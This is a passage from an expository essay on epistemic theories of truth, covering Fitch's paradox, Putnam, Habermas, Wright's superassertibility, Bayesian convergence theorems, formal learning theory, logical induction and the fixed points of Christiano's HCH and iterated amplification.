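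This has odd results for ordinary facts. Even in intuitionistic logic, the claim that every truth is knowable implies that if nobody ever knows *p*, then *p* is false. So if nobody ever finds out whether the number of books was even, it wasn't even, and it also wasn't not even. To avoid this contradiction, an intuitionist has to deny that any question of this kind is never answered, and can say only that not every question gets an answer. This may be reasonable in mathematics, but it is hard to believe about books.

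Other philosophers have restricted the claim that every truth is knowable. Neil Tennant applied it only to statements that somebody could know without contradiction, which excludes Fitch's. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig objected that the only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant replied that philosophers often restrict principles like this, and that the interesting dispute is about truths that are unknowable because of their subject matter, not because of logic alone. Michael Dummett restricted the principle to basic statements and defined the truth of complex ones in terms of their parts.

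Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno revived the paradox without using Fitch's statement. They assume that a statement is true exactly when it is knowable, as Dummett held for basic statements, and that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. If *p* is true, somebody could know it, and so somebody could know that somebody knows it. "Somebody knows *p*" is therefore knowable, and so it is true. But their argument depends on the assumption that whatever people *could* know is already true, which looks wrong. Even if the number of books is in fact even, it could have been odd, and somebody could then have known that it was odd.

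Dorothy Edgington separates the situation in which people know something from the situation they know about. If somebody had counted the books, they might have been able to know that in our situation, where nobody counted, the number was even and nobody ever knew it. Williamson objects that this person could not think about our situation in particular, as opposed to all the others in which nobody counted. A few logicians go further and accept that some contradictions are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong.

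It seems simplest to accept that Fitch's statements are unknowable. This doesn't undermine Peirce's hope about questions people actually investigate, because someone who wants to know how many books there are can count them. It is more of a problem for a definition of truth, which has to cover every truth, including the ones nobody investigates.

### When investigating changes the answer

If you wake someone to ask whether she is asleep, she can honestly say no, but her answer doesn't show whether she was asleep before you asked. Definitions of truth in terms of what people *would* believe have the same problem, which Robert Shope discussed in 1978 as the "conditional fallacy".

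Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, gives this example: "Ideal conditions for inquiry will never come about." Suppose this is true, as most people would expect. If truth is what inquirers would believe in ideal conditions, then inquirers in those conditions would believe that ideal conditions will never come about. They would be wrong, because they would be in ideal conditions, and the definition was meant to rule out such errors. If they instead noticed what conditions they were in, they wouldn't believe the statement, so by the definition it isn't true now, contrary to what we supposed.

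More generally, we can't define a fact by what a test *would* show unless carrying out the test is guaranteed not to change the fact.

In 1982 Alvin Plantinga used a similar argument to derive the even stranger result that inquirers are already in ideal conditions. Let Q be the statement "inquirers are in ideal conditions". By the definition, Q is true exactly if inquirers in ideal conditions would believe Q. If inquirers were in ideal conditions but didn't believe that they were, Q would be true without meeting the definition. So anyone in ideal conditions would have to believe Q. That is all the definition requires for Q to be true, so Q is true.

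Wright notices that the same reasoning would prove that an all-knowing being exists. The proof starts from the seemingly harmless formula that a statement is true if and only if an all-knowing being, supposing there were one, would believe it. When the statement is "there is an all-knowing being", Plantinga's steps lead to the conclusion that there is one. Nobody should accept such an easy proof, so something must be wrong with the formula. According to Wright, an all-knowing being would believe whatever *would* be true if that being existed, and this may differ from what is actually true.

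Wright repairs the definition of truth in the same way. On his version, if somebody judged a statement in good enough conditions, the statement would be true exactly if that person believed it. This compares belief with what would be true in those conditions, not with what is true now. It also avoids the problem with Fitch's statement about the books. If somebody judged that statement in good enough conditions, they would find out whether the number was even, so the statement would be false and they wouldn't believe it. But Wright accepts that the repaired principle is no longer a definition, because it doesn't specify what makes a statement true when nobody is in a position to judge it.

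### Putnam, 1981 to 1994

Hilary Putnam, the American philosopher whose work Plantinga was criticising, had tied truth to ideal conditions to avoid what he called metaphysical realism. On that view, a theory could pass every test by which people judge theories and still be false, which Putnam found unintelligible. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he proposed calling a statement true if it would be justified in "epistemically ideal conditions", meaning ideal conditions for finding out. He compared these conditions to frictionless surfaces, which physicists reason about although none exist. He said that truth doesn't depend on what anyone can justify here and now, but that it isn't independent of all justification. He also expected truth to be stable, so that ideal conditions would never justify both a statement and its negation.

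Many readers took Putnam to mean that a single ideal state of inquiry could be good for answering every question. In the preface to *Realism with a Human Face* (1990), he said he had never thought this, and called the idea "fantastic (or utopian)". One reason he gave was that verifying some statements makes it impossible to verify others. He now spoke of better and worse conditions for judging each statement. To judge whether there is a chair in his study, for instance, he should look in the study with the lights on, while sober and clear-headed.

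This version is more realistic, but it doesn't avoid the conditional fallacy. If nobody is in Putnam's study and he goes in to check, then somebody is. This version may also bring back the single ideal state that Putnam wanted to avoid. A verdict is stable only if no further information would overturn it. But almost any information can matter to almost any question, given some background beliefs, as Wright's grey flash illustrates. Conditions good enough to settle one question permanently might therefore have to include all the information there is.

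Questions that no evidence could settle cause another problem. Suppose that even the best conditions would give nobody any evidence about whether a certain particle was in the left half of a box at noon. Putnam's definition then implies that it isn't true that the particle was in the left half. But then it is true that the particle *wasn't* in the left half, and the definition implies that the best conditions would provide evidence of that, which contradicts what we supposed. Wright thinks a defender of the definition has to revise classical logic here and stop assuming that, for every statement, evidence either is or isn't available.

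By the early 1990s Putnam had abandoned the definition, and he explained why in his Dewey Lectures of 1994. He used the case of Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. It may be true that Borden killed them with an axe even if nobody can ever establish it, and what would make it true, he said, is "simply that Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe". Putnam had come to think that understanding a sentence takes more than the ability to recognise evidence for it, since we can imagine how things were even when we can't check. If so, a truth that nobody can verify isn't mysterious.

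Wright thinks that Putnam gave up more than he needed to. We can't find out what Borden did because we weren't there, but a witness in the house could have seen it. Wright's repaired principle allows for truths like this, which only our circumstances keep us from knowing. It excludes facts that no possible observer could get right, however well placed. Putnam may have wanted to allow those too. He said that "there are no intelligent extra-terrestrials" might correspond to reality even if nobody could verify it in principle. Wright replies that someone who knew enough about how life begins and what the universe contains could form a sound opinion on it. He argues that if even the best possible opinion could be wrong, Putnam is close to the metaphysical realism he set out to reject.

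Wright's principle fits the Borden case, but it doesn't restore the original definition. As with the observer counting Churchill's sneezes, what Borden did would explain the witness's opinion, not the other way round.

### Habermas: agreement among free and equal speakers

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also defined truth by ideal conditions and later changed his mind, but he began with conversation instead of evidence. Mingers and Standing (2017), in *A Framework for Validating IS Research*, summarise his consensus theory as the view that truth is what a relevant community of enquirers agrees about. Real communities often agree because of pressure or habit, so Habermas counted only the agreement people would reach in what he called an ideal speech situation. In that situation, everyone may take part and has an equal chance to make and question claims, and people give way only to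 the better argument.

These rules exclude Peirce's method of authority, since nobody can punish a dissenter. But free and equal speakers can still all overlook the same thing, as people did with Kelvin's calculation before Perry. Habermas could also require the speakers to have all the evidence and unlimited time, but that would bring back the ideal limit of inquiry and its problems.

In *Truth and Justification*, which appeared in German in 1999 and in English in 2003, Habermas gave up the consensus theory of truth. He accepted his critics' point that a claim can survive the best discussion people could have and still turn out to be false. People agree on a claim because they think they have good reasons to believe it is true, but their agreement doesn't make it true. He also paid more attention to what people do outside discussions. Someone who walks across a bridge relies on the bridge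 itself rather than on a consensus about it. People start arguing when something they relied on fails, and they go back to relying on things once the argument has satisfied them.

Habermas kept the older theory for morality. He thought no independent world of moral facts could prove a moral agreement wrong the way a collapsing bridge can prove engineers wrong. In his view, a moral rule is right if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion under ideal conditions.

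### Superassertibility

Wright also thinks that truth may consist in different things in different subjects, but he doesn't use ideal conditions to describe the kind that depends on justification. A claim is *assertible* if the information people have at the time warrants it. Kelvin's figure, for example, was arguably assertible until Perry objected. A claim is *superassertible* if people could obtain information that warrants it, and it would stay warranted however closely they examined that warrant and however much more they learned.

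Wright's definition doesn't require a final state of information. We can say that every improvement on today's evidence would support a claim without supposing that there is a best possible state of evidence, just as every whole number from 11 onwards is greater than 10 even though there is no last one. Richard Rorty objected that an audience so ideal that convincing it would guarantee truth is as impossible as a largest integer, but Wright doesn't need such an audience. He also doesn't need Putnam's list of conditions that are good enough for each question.

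As with Peirce's final opinion, nobody can be certain that a claim is superassertible. A claim that has survived a single debate, whether between people or AI systems, has met only a small part of the requirement.

A superassertible claim may also rest on evidence that is positive but, as Wright admits, "enduringly weak". Suppose that the only trace of a medieval quarrel is one letter by a fairly reliable monk, and that nothing else about it will ever turn up. Historians have some reason to believe the monk, and no further research will remove that reason. If it is enough to warrant his story, the story is superassertible, even though he could easily have made it up.

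Superassertibility can serve as truth only if it satisfies the basic principles about truth. Wright lists some of these, including that to assert something is to present it as true, that truth differs from justification, and that a true statement never stops being true. The most important is that it is true that P exactly when P. Wright therefore has to show that it is superassertible that P exactly when P, and he does so for subjects that meet certain conditions.

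The main condition is that people could in principle recognise every truth in the subject, and that this follows from the idea of the subject itself. Wright also assumes that whatever people could know is superassertible, because knowledge needs reasons that further discoveries wouldn't permanently defeat. So if a statement P is true, people could know it, and it is superassertible. Suppose instead that P were superassertible but false. Its negation would be true and, by the same reasoning, superassertible. But Wright says a statement and its negation can't both be superassertible, as long as people with the information supporting one could always obtain the information supporting the other, and no body of information supports both.

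That last proviso assumes that Quine's problem of equally good rivals doesn't arise. If two communities could never combine what they know, because each interprets the other's evidence through its own theory, a claim might be superassertible for one and its negation for the other. The main condition is a version of the assumption that every truth is knowable, which is the target of Fitch's proof, though Wright needs it only within one subject. "That joke was funny, and nobody will ever know it" is partly about who knows what, so Wright could presumably say it doesn't belong to comedy.

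In *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema*, Smith argues that Wright hasn't properly motivated a premise that his proof depends on. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that many tests can go wrong even in ideal conditions. For example, a fair coin can land heads in most of a long run of tosses, however carefully people toss it. In *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, Wright (1994) tries to answer Williamson's objection that superassertibility could serve as truth only in very limited subjects.

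### Comedy, morals and physics

Wright's favourite example of a suitable subject is comedy. It makes no sense to say that a situation is funny but that no human being could, even in principle, see that it is. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, suggests that morality may be similar. If an act is wrong, a careful and receptive person should be able to recognise this. Anyone who thinks right and wrong depend on God's will, or on consequences too complicated to calculate, will disagree. Those who accept the comparison can say that a moral claim is true if they can justify it morally and it would stay justified however much more thought they gave it.

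Many people think that in physics, by contrast, a claim can be superassertible without being true. Two groups of physicists could start from different assumptions, follow the best scientific methods without making a mistake, and end up with incompatible theories. It seems possible that one theory is right about the world and the other isn't, even if no further research would reveal which.

Wright offers two tests of whether claims about a subject describe something independent of the people who discuss it. One is whether disagreement about the subject means somebody has made a mistake. If two photographs of the same scene are incompatible, a camera must have been faulty or misused. Wright doubts that disagreements about animals, mercy killing or sexual morality must involve such a mistake, though they often do.

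The other test is whether the supposed facts explain anything besides people's beliefs about them. Ice on a pond explains why people believe the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why someone slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. An obligation to keep a promise may explain why people think they should keep it and, through that belief, what they do. It is hard to find anything the obligation explains except through people's awareness of it. The age of the Earth passes the test easily, since it explains the proportions of lead in ores that formed long before anyone could hold an opinion about them.

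Wright accepts that superassertibility depends on the standards people already use in a subject. Moral standards might improve over time and lead different societies to agree. But they might instead be specific to a culture or period, in which case a moral claim could be superassertible in one society and not in another. Wright doesn't think moral realism would be much comfort then, because if there were independent moral facts, some societies, possibly including ours, would be bound to miss them.

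## 1962 to 2016: theorems on when inquirers converge, and on what

Quine suspected that two communities with different starting assumptions could study the same world forever and never agree. From 1962 on, mathematicians and philosophers proved theorems about when inquirers will end up agreeing and when they will agree on the truth.

Most of these theorems are about Bayesians. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability before collecting evidence, and these starting probabilities are the Bayesian's *prior*. After each observation, the Bayesian multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Liszka notes that Peirce, by contrast, refused to give probabilities to hypotheses, and would say only how often a method of reasoning leads people to correct conclusions. But the theorems still bear on his hope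 that people who start with opposite views will come to share one.

### Merging of opinions

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 30 percent of the time, and Clara and Dan are trying to find this out by tossing it. Clara has no idea what to expect, so she spreads her probability evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(1,1). Dan suspects that the coin favours heads, and his prior is Beta(8,2). Someone with the prior Beta(*a*,*b*) who sees *h* heads in *n* tosses will estimate the bias as

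(*a* + *h*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Dan reasons as if he had already seen eight heads and two tails, and Clara as if she had seen one of each. Before the first toss, Clara's estimate is 0.5 and Dan's is 0.8. After 100 tosses with 30 heads, they are 0.304 and 0.345. After 10,000 tosses with 3,000 heads, both are about 0.300, because Dan's ten imaginary tosses now hardly matter.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything that could happen in an endless series of observations *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on. The theorem assumes that Q gives probability zero to anything that P gives probability zero, which mathematicians write as Q ≪ P. Then, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the two opinions merge:

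sup |P(A | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − Q(A | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)| → 0 as *n* → ∞, with Q-probability 1.

Here A can be any event, including one that depends on the whole infinite future, and "sup" means the largest disagreement over all such events. If P and Q give probability zero to exactly the same events, as Clara's and Dan's probabilities do, then both people are certain that their opinions will merge.

The assumption is stricter than it looks. Suppose the coin is fair, and a third person, Eve, is certain of this from the start. Clara gives a positive probability to every range of biases around 0.5, but none to 0.5 itself, since it is only one point among infinitely many. As they see more tosses, Clara and Eve will come to agree almost exactly about the next toss. But they will never agree on whether the proportion of heads will settle at exactly 0.5, which Eve is certain of and Clara gives probability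 zero.

A result that holds "with probability 1" is also not quite guaranteed. It is logically possible, though the probability is zero, for a fair coin to land heads a third of the time forever. Anyone watching would reasonably conclude that the coin was biased.

### Convergence to the truth

Two people's opinions can merge without either being right. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a theorem that also covers convergence to the truth. They gave probabilities to the sentences of a formal language that can express arithmetic as well as facts about the world. A possible world *w* makes each of these sentences true or false. An inquirer checks a list of evidence sentences one at a time, and Eₙ(*w*) stands for the results of the first *n* checks in world *w*.

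The theorem assumes that the evidence *separates* the worlds. In other words, for any two different worlds, at least one check would come out differently. Then, for every sentence H in the language,

P(H | Eₙ(*w*)) → 1 if H is true in *w*, and P(H | Eₙ(*w*)) → 0 if H is false in *w*,

except for a set of worlds to which P gives probability zero. If a second person gives probability zero to the same sets of worlds, both of them will reach the truth, and so they will also agree with each other.

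Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, traces the part about truth to a 1937 result by the mathematician Paul Lévy and explains why such results hold. Suppose Clara thinks today that a hypothesis is 60 percent likely. She may assign it a different probability tomorrow, but if she averages the probabilities she might assign, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, she gets 60 percent again. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident already. Mathematicians call a quantity that stays constant on average like this a martingale, and under fairly mild conditions a martingale converges with probability 1. If the evidence eventually distinguishes every world from every other, Clara's probability can converge only to 1 or 0.

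The separation assumption excludes some ordinary questions. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, imagines someone who hears the results of endless tosses of a coin and has to work out whether it favours heads or tails, and also whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal which side the coin favours but never its denomination. Newton's resting and drifting universes pose the same problem. The theorem therefore doesn't answer Quine's objection that two theories might tie for best, because it assumes that there are no ties. It also doesn't help with Churchill's sneezes, because no evidence of them is left to check.

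### How a whole community can agree on a falsehood

Now suppose the members of a community disagree about the coin's exact bias but are all certain that it doesn't favour tails, so they give probability zero to every bias below 0.5. One member otherwise shares Clara's prior, and another shares Dan's. Before the first toss, their estimates of the bias are 0.750 and 0.807.

After 100 tosses with 30 heads, the two inquirers' estimates of the coin's bias are 0.511 and 0.513. After 10,000 tosses with 3,000 heads, both are 0.500 to three decimal places, although the true bias is 0.3. The inquirers started out disagreeing, updated correctly on the same evidence, and reached a false consensus that gets firmer with every toss.

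This doesn't contradict either theorem. The members agree on what is possible, so their opinions merge, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they would. The convergence theorem allows exceptions in cases that the prior gives probability zero, and the truth is one of those cases. In 1963 the statistician David Freedman showed that when a process has finitely many possible outcomes, as a coin or a die does, a Bayesian can count on finding the true chances if and only if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of them, however small. Clara's original prior meets this condition for every bias, but the community's priors give zero probability to some neighbourhood of 0.3.

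An outsider would notice that something had gone wrong, because the chance of a fair coin landing heads 3,000 times or fewer in 10,000 tosses is below 1 in 10³⁵⁰. But Bayesian updating only compares the hypotheses people have allowed for, and 0.5 is the best of those. To do better, somebody has to question the assumption they all share, as John Perry did when he questioned whether the Earth was rigid, and updating doesn't provide a way to do this.

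If a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, an inquirer can keep an open mind in Freedman's sense and still fail to converge on the truth. One such process is a lump of uranium giving off particles, if we set no upper limit on the number it can give off in a minute. Belot reports Freedman's result that for any two hypotheses about the chances in such a process, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first but leads to near-certainty in the second when the first is true. Some special priors avoid the problem, but statisticians have to choose them carefully.

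### Reaching the truth without being able to tell

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold studied methods of inquiry without using probabilities. A method here is any rule that turns the observations so far into a guess. It *identifies the answer in the limit* if, for every sequence of observations that could occur, it changes its guess only finitely many times and its last guess is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* lists Putnam, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly among the philosophers who developed this work into a theory of how people should investigate.

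Suppose someone watches a lamp every night, knowing that it will flash on only finitely many nights, and wants to know whether the number of those nights will be odd or even. The watcher can count the nights with a flash so far and answer accordingly. After the last flash, this answer will be right and will never change.

But the watcher can never tell that this has happened, because the lamp could always flash again. Wikipedia's *Language identification in the limit* describes a stricter standard that Gold used for comparison, which also requires the learner to announce at some point that the guess is correct. No method could meet that standard for the lamp. Similarly, inquirers could reach Peirce's final opinion on a yes-or-no question but never be able to tell that they had.

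Now suppose that the watcher doesn't know whether the flashes will ever stop, and wants to find out. No method can be sure of answering this question correctly, even in the limit. To see why, suppose that somebody has a method and that an opponent controls the lamp:

1. The opponent keeps the lamp dark until the method's answer is "the flashes will stop". This has to happen eventually, because if the lamp stayed dark forever, that would be the right answer.
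2. The opponent then makes the lamp flash every night until the answer changes to "the flashes will go on forever". This has to happen too, for a similar reason.
3. The opponent goes back to keeping the lamp dark, and repeats the whole process without end.

The lamp flashes on infinitely many nights, and the method never settles on an answer. The proof doesn't depend on how clever the method is or how much computing power it uses. (It also doesn't require a real opponent. A lamp could happen to flash in this pattern by itself.)

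In Gold's own examples, a learner hears the sentences of an unknown language one at a time, in any order, and eventually hears all of them. If the learner knows that the language has only finitely many sentences, it can succeed by always guessing that the language consists of the sentences heard so far. But if the language could also be an infinite one that contains all the sentences of the others, no method works in every case. A teacher can repeat a finite list of sentences until the learner guesses that list, add a new sentence, wait for the learner to guess the longer list, and continue in this way through the whole infinite language.

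The community with the coin went wrong because it considered too few possibilities, whereas Gold's learner cannot succeed once it has to consider one more. Peirce's advice to hope that the question at hand has a discoverable answer is harder to follow than it sounds, because whether a question can be answered in the limit depends partly on which possibilities the inquirer rules out beforehand, and ruling out too many can exclude the truth.

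### Belot: Bayesians have to be certain of their own success

A Bayesian can watch the lamp too. Each night's observation rules out some possible sequences, and in the end only the true one remains, so the evidence separates the worlds. The convergence theorem then implies that she assigns probability 1 to reaching the truth about whether the flashes will stop. But the opponent can fool her in the same way as anyone else.

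Belot thinks this is a serious problem for Bayesians ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His test for them is lenient. If the flashes stop, the Bayesian passes as long as, from some point on, her probability that they will stop remains at one half or more. If they don't stop, it has to remain below one half from some point on. He proves that every prior fails even this test on infinitely many sequences, and that any finite record of dark nights and flashes could be the start of one. Yet Bayesian theory requires her to give these sequences a total probability of zero.

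Belot objects that Bayesians aren't allowed to think they might fail. He doesn't blame them for failing, because every other method also fails on some sequences. Someone choosing between priors can see that each one fails on some sequences, and that fixing a prior to work on some of these makes it fail on others. But once she has chosen a prior, she has to be certain that she will never meet a sequence on which it fails.

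He also argues that failure is, in one sense, the normal outcome. Suppose the Bayesian is open-minded, meaning that no finite amount of evidence could permanently settle the matter for her. Two players take turns extending the record of the lamp, each adding as many nights as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can on every turn add nights that push the Bayesian's probability above one half, followed by nights that push it below, so she never stops changing her mind. In topology, a set of sequences counts as "typical" if the second player can always force the resulting sequence into it. The sequences that defeat an open-minded Bayesian are typical in this sense.

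Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that topology is a bad guide to what people should expect. In a topologically typical infinite sequence of coin tosses, the proportion of heads never converges. People who treated typical sequences as likely would therefore have to be practically certain, before tossing any coin, that the proportion of heads wouldn't converge, which would be a much stranger prejudice than the one Belot criticises. Cisewski and colleagues suggest that scientists are modest if their opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disputes.

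This is a good answer to the argument about typical sequences, but the basic difficulty remains, because the opponent with the lamp can defeat any prior whether or not such sequences are typical.

Other philosophers have changed the rules of probability. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, notes that the convergence theorems rely on a rule called countable additivity. If the flashes stop, the last one came on night 1, or night 2, or night 3, and so on (or there were none at all). Countable additivity requires the probabilities of these cases to add up to the probability that the flashes stop. Without the rule, each case could have probability zero even if the probability that the flashes stop is one half. Elga shows that people who reject the rule can doubt, as strongly as they like, that they will reach the truth. Brian Weatherson gets a similar result by letting people have a range of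 probabilities for a hypothesis instead of a single number.

Dropping countable additivity may have too serious a drawback. Gong and colleagues, in the journal *Ergo*, show that the "modest" probabilities that Elga and others recommend can be deceptive, meaning that they converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. A person who may become certain of a falsehood is not obviously better off than one who is too sure of avoiding that outcome.

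Huttegger keeps the usual rules but adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. This distinguishes hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate from those that people expect to lie beyond its reach. For some hypotheses of the second kind, a Bayesian can give a probability that is not infinitely small to never reaching the truth. *Pride and Probability* stays within standard Bayesian theory and separates problems where Belot's objection applies from those where it doesn't apply because success is topologically typical as well as certain according to the prior.

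Whichever reply is best, Belot's argument strengthens Glymour and John Earman's earlier point that the theorem shows only that a Bayesian *expects* to reach the truth. The community that excluded every bias below 0.5 was also certain that it would reach the truth. Its members calculated their chances of success from the same priors that made them fail, so their confidence was no evidence that they would succeed.

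### Logical induction

All these Bayesians are also unrealistically good at logic. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before anyone has calculated the digit. Real mathematicians and computers can't do this, and they learn many things just by thinking longer. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, developed a theory of how such reasoners should form beliefs.

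"Logical Induction" treats beliefs as market prices. On day *n*, every mathematical sentence φ has a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1, and a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves more and more theorems from a fixed set of axioms. Traders buy and sell shares using strategies that a computer can work out in reasonable (polynomial) time. A trader *exploits* the market if their possible losses are limited but their possible gains are not, where "possible" means compatible with what the deductive process has shown so far. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader can exploit them.

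For example, if the price of a share in "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one every day. Once the proof appeared, each share would be worth $1, and the trader's profit would grow by 50 cents a day without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can calculate prices that no trader can exploit. Their algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and looks for prices at which the traders, taken together, have almost nothing to gain. The traders react to the prices, so the prices have to take those reactions into account. If small changes in price cause only small changes in what the traders do, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a set of prices that the traders' reactions leave unchanged.

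The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Where it settles depends on the sentence:

- If the axioms prove the sentence, its price converges to 1.
- If the axioms refute it, its price converges to 0.
- If the axioms neither prove nor refute it, its price converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1.

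The proof for undecidable sentences uses a trader with one dollar. If the price of an undecidable sentence sank towards zero, the trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on. The trader would never spend more than a dollar but would collect an unlimited number of shares. Since nobody can refute the sentence, each share might still be worth $1, so the trader's possible gains have no limit. A similar argument shows that the price can't rise to $1 either.

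The prices therefore settle on what the axioms prove, which is not always what is true. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they can't prove that they are. Almost all mathematicians believe that they are consistent. If so, the sentence "the axioms of arithmetic are consistent" is true, but a logical inductor that uses these axioms will keep its price below 1 forever.

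The prices can also settle on a falsehood. By the same result of Gödel's, we could add the false axiom "the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. A logical inductor that used the enlarged set of axioms would become ever more confident of this falsehood. As with the community and the coin, the error would arise because the starting assumptions exclude the truth.

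Unlike the Bayesian theorems, these results have no exceptions of probability zero. But no computer program can work out how long the prices will take to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by showing that such a program could tell whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do. Someone could even replace all the prices on day 23 with nonsense, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. We therefore can't conclude from these theorems that the price on a particular day is close to its final value.

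If convergence were the only aim, a much simpler method would do. We could price every sentence at $0 and change the price to $1 if a proof turned up. This identifies in the limit which sentences are provable, just as a watcher who says "no" until a lamp flashes will eventually be right about whether it ever flashes. Logical inductors can also anticipate proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer to run on each new input. For all large enough *n*, the price of "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" will be close to $1 by day *n*, even if the program wouldn't finish running on that input until long afterwards. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" will be close to 10 cents until somebody can calculate the digit.

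The inductor's prices also cover sentences about its own future prices. This leads to the self-trust theorem, which is roughly

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

Even if φ has a low price today, its price conditional on the inductor later pricing it above 95 cents will be at least about 95 cents. Today's conditional prices therefore follow the later prices, which is one reason AI safety researchers have compared logical induction with HCH.

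The theorem needs "roughly" because some sentences are about their own prices. One such sentence is "my price on day 1,000 will be below 50 cents". If its price that day is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so someone who knew that price in advance should value the sentence at zero rather than 50 cents. The exact version of the theorem avoids this by slightly blurring the threshold, so no one can tell from the condition precisely which side of 50 cents the price will be on.

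A logical inductor's self-trust is a relation between its earlier and later prices, so it doesn't show that either set is accurate. An inductor that started from a false axiom about arithmetic would trust its future prices just as much, and would be wrong to trust them about that axiom.

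## 2016 to 2020: iterated amplification and its fixed points

A logical inductor's beliefs improve as it runs longer. Developers who use iterated amplification instead try to improve an AI system's answers by training it to imitate a person who can consult it. They are trying to approach an ideal called HCH, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in a January 2016 blog post that he later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018).

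Christiano imagines a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he could consult the machine. The Hugh it imitates therefore has a machine, which imitates another Hugh with a machine, and so on. Christiano wanted to define precisely what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for. He considered this setup, HCH, the best available statement of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

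Like Peirce's final opinion, HCH is about what would happen in conditions nobody can bring about. But Peirce's inquirers form a community and can make new measurements, while HCH contains only one person's thinking, repeated many times, and whatever data that person is given.

The quality of HCH's answers would depend on who Hugh is and how long each copy has to think. The commenter cousin_it asked what HCH could do with ten levels of copies if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion copies, who would do three million years of work in total, but each copy would work for only a day. The commenter replied that a day isn't even long enough to become fluent in calculus.

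People who share this doubt think that a scientist has to hold a whole subject in mind to make progress on it, and that a copy might spend its entire day catching up. One reply is that many short-lived workers can share any knowledge that people can write down formally, although they will use it much more slowly than an expert would. That seems right for checking a proof, but it is less clear that a billion one-day workers would think of a new theory.

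### HCH as an equation

A *policy* is a complete way of answering questions, which pairs every possible question with an answer. If *p* is a policy, let A(*p*) be Hugh's own policy when he is allowed to consult *p*. HCH is then a policy that satisfies

*p* = A(*p*).

Iterated amplification tries to reach such a policy by repetition. Developers start with a model whose policy is *p*₀, which may be no better than random, and train each new model to imitate Hugh consulting the previous one:

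*p*ₙ₊₁ = A(*p*ₙ).

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes HCH as "the fixed point" that this kind of training approaches. This assumes that a fixed point exists, that there is only one, and that repeating the training leads to it. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how Hugh uses his machine.

Suppose that Hugh consults the machine only about questions strictly simpler than the one he is working on, and that no chain of simpler and simpler questions goes on forever. Then there is exactly one fixed point. Hugh answers the simplest questions without help, so those answers don't depend on the machine. They determine his answers to slightly harder questions, and so on.

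There can't be a second fixed point. If two policies both satisfied the equation but disagreed, there would be a simplest question on which they disagreed. Hugh would consult them only about simpler questions, where they agree, so he would hear the same things from both and give the same answer. Popescu (2012), in *More on Well-Founded Relations*, states this result in a form that a computer can check. (It assumes that Hugh always responds in the same way to the same information.)

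In this case the starting model doesn't matter either. After one round of perfect training, the new model gives Hugh's answers to all the questions he can handle alone. After two rounds it also gives his answers to questions that need one level of help, and each further round adds a level.

If Hugh just repeats the machine's reply, every policy is a fixed point, and less obvious loops have a similar effect. For example, Hugh might try to date a layer of rock by asking how old its fossils are, and the copy who gets that question might ask how old the rock is. Any age would satisfy both of them. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, suggested that Hugh ask only "smaller" questions. A third, Vaniver, suggested sending each copy the whole chain of questions that led to theirs, so that they could notice a loop and report that they were stuck.

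Developers can also guarantee that questions shrink by attaching a budget to each one. If Hugh receives a question with a budget of ten, he can pass on only questions with a budget of nine, and a copy with a budget of zero has to answer alone. This gives exactly one fixed point. But Hugh's answer with a budget of ten may differ from his answer with a budget of eleven, so the fixed point isn't the end of inquiry in Peirce's sense. The equation doesn't determine whether the answers settle as the budget grows.

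### When there is no fixed answer

Now suppose Hugh asks the machine the yes-or-no question he receives, then gives the opposite of its answer. No fixed yes-or-no answer satisfies the equation. If the first model outputs yes, the second outputs no, the third outputs yes, and so on, so training never settles.

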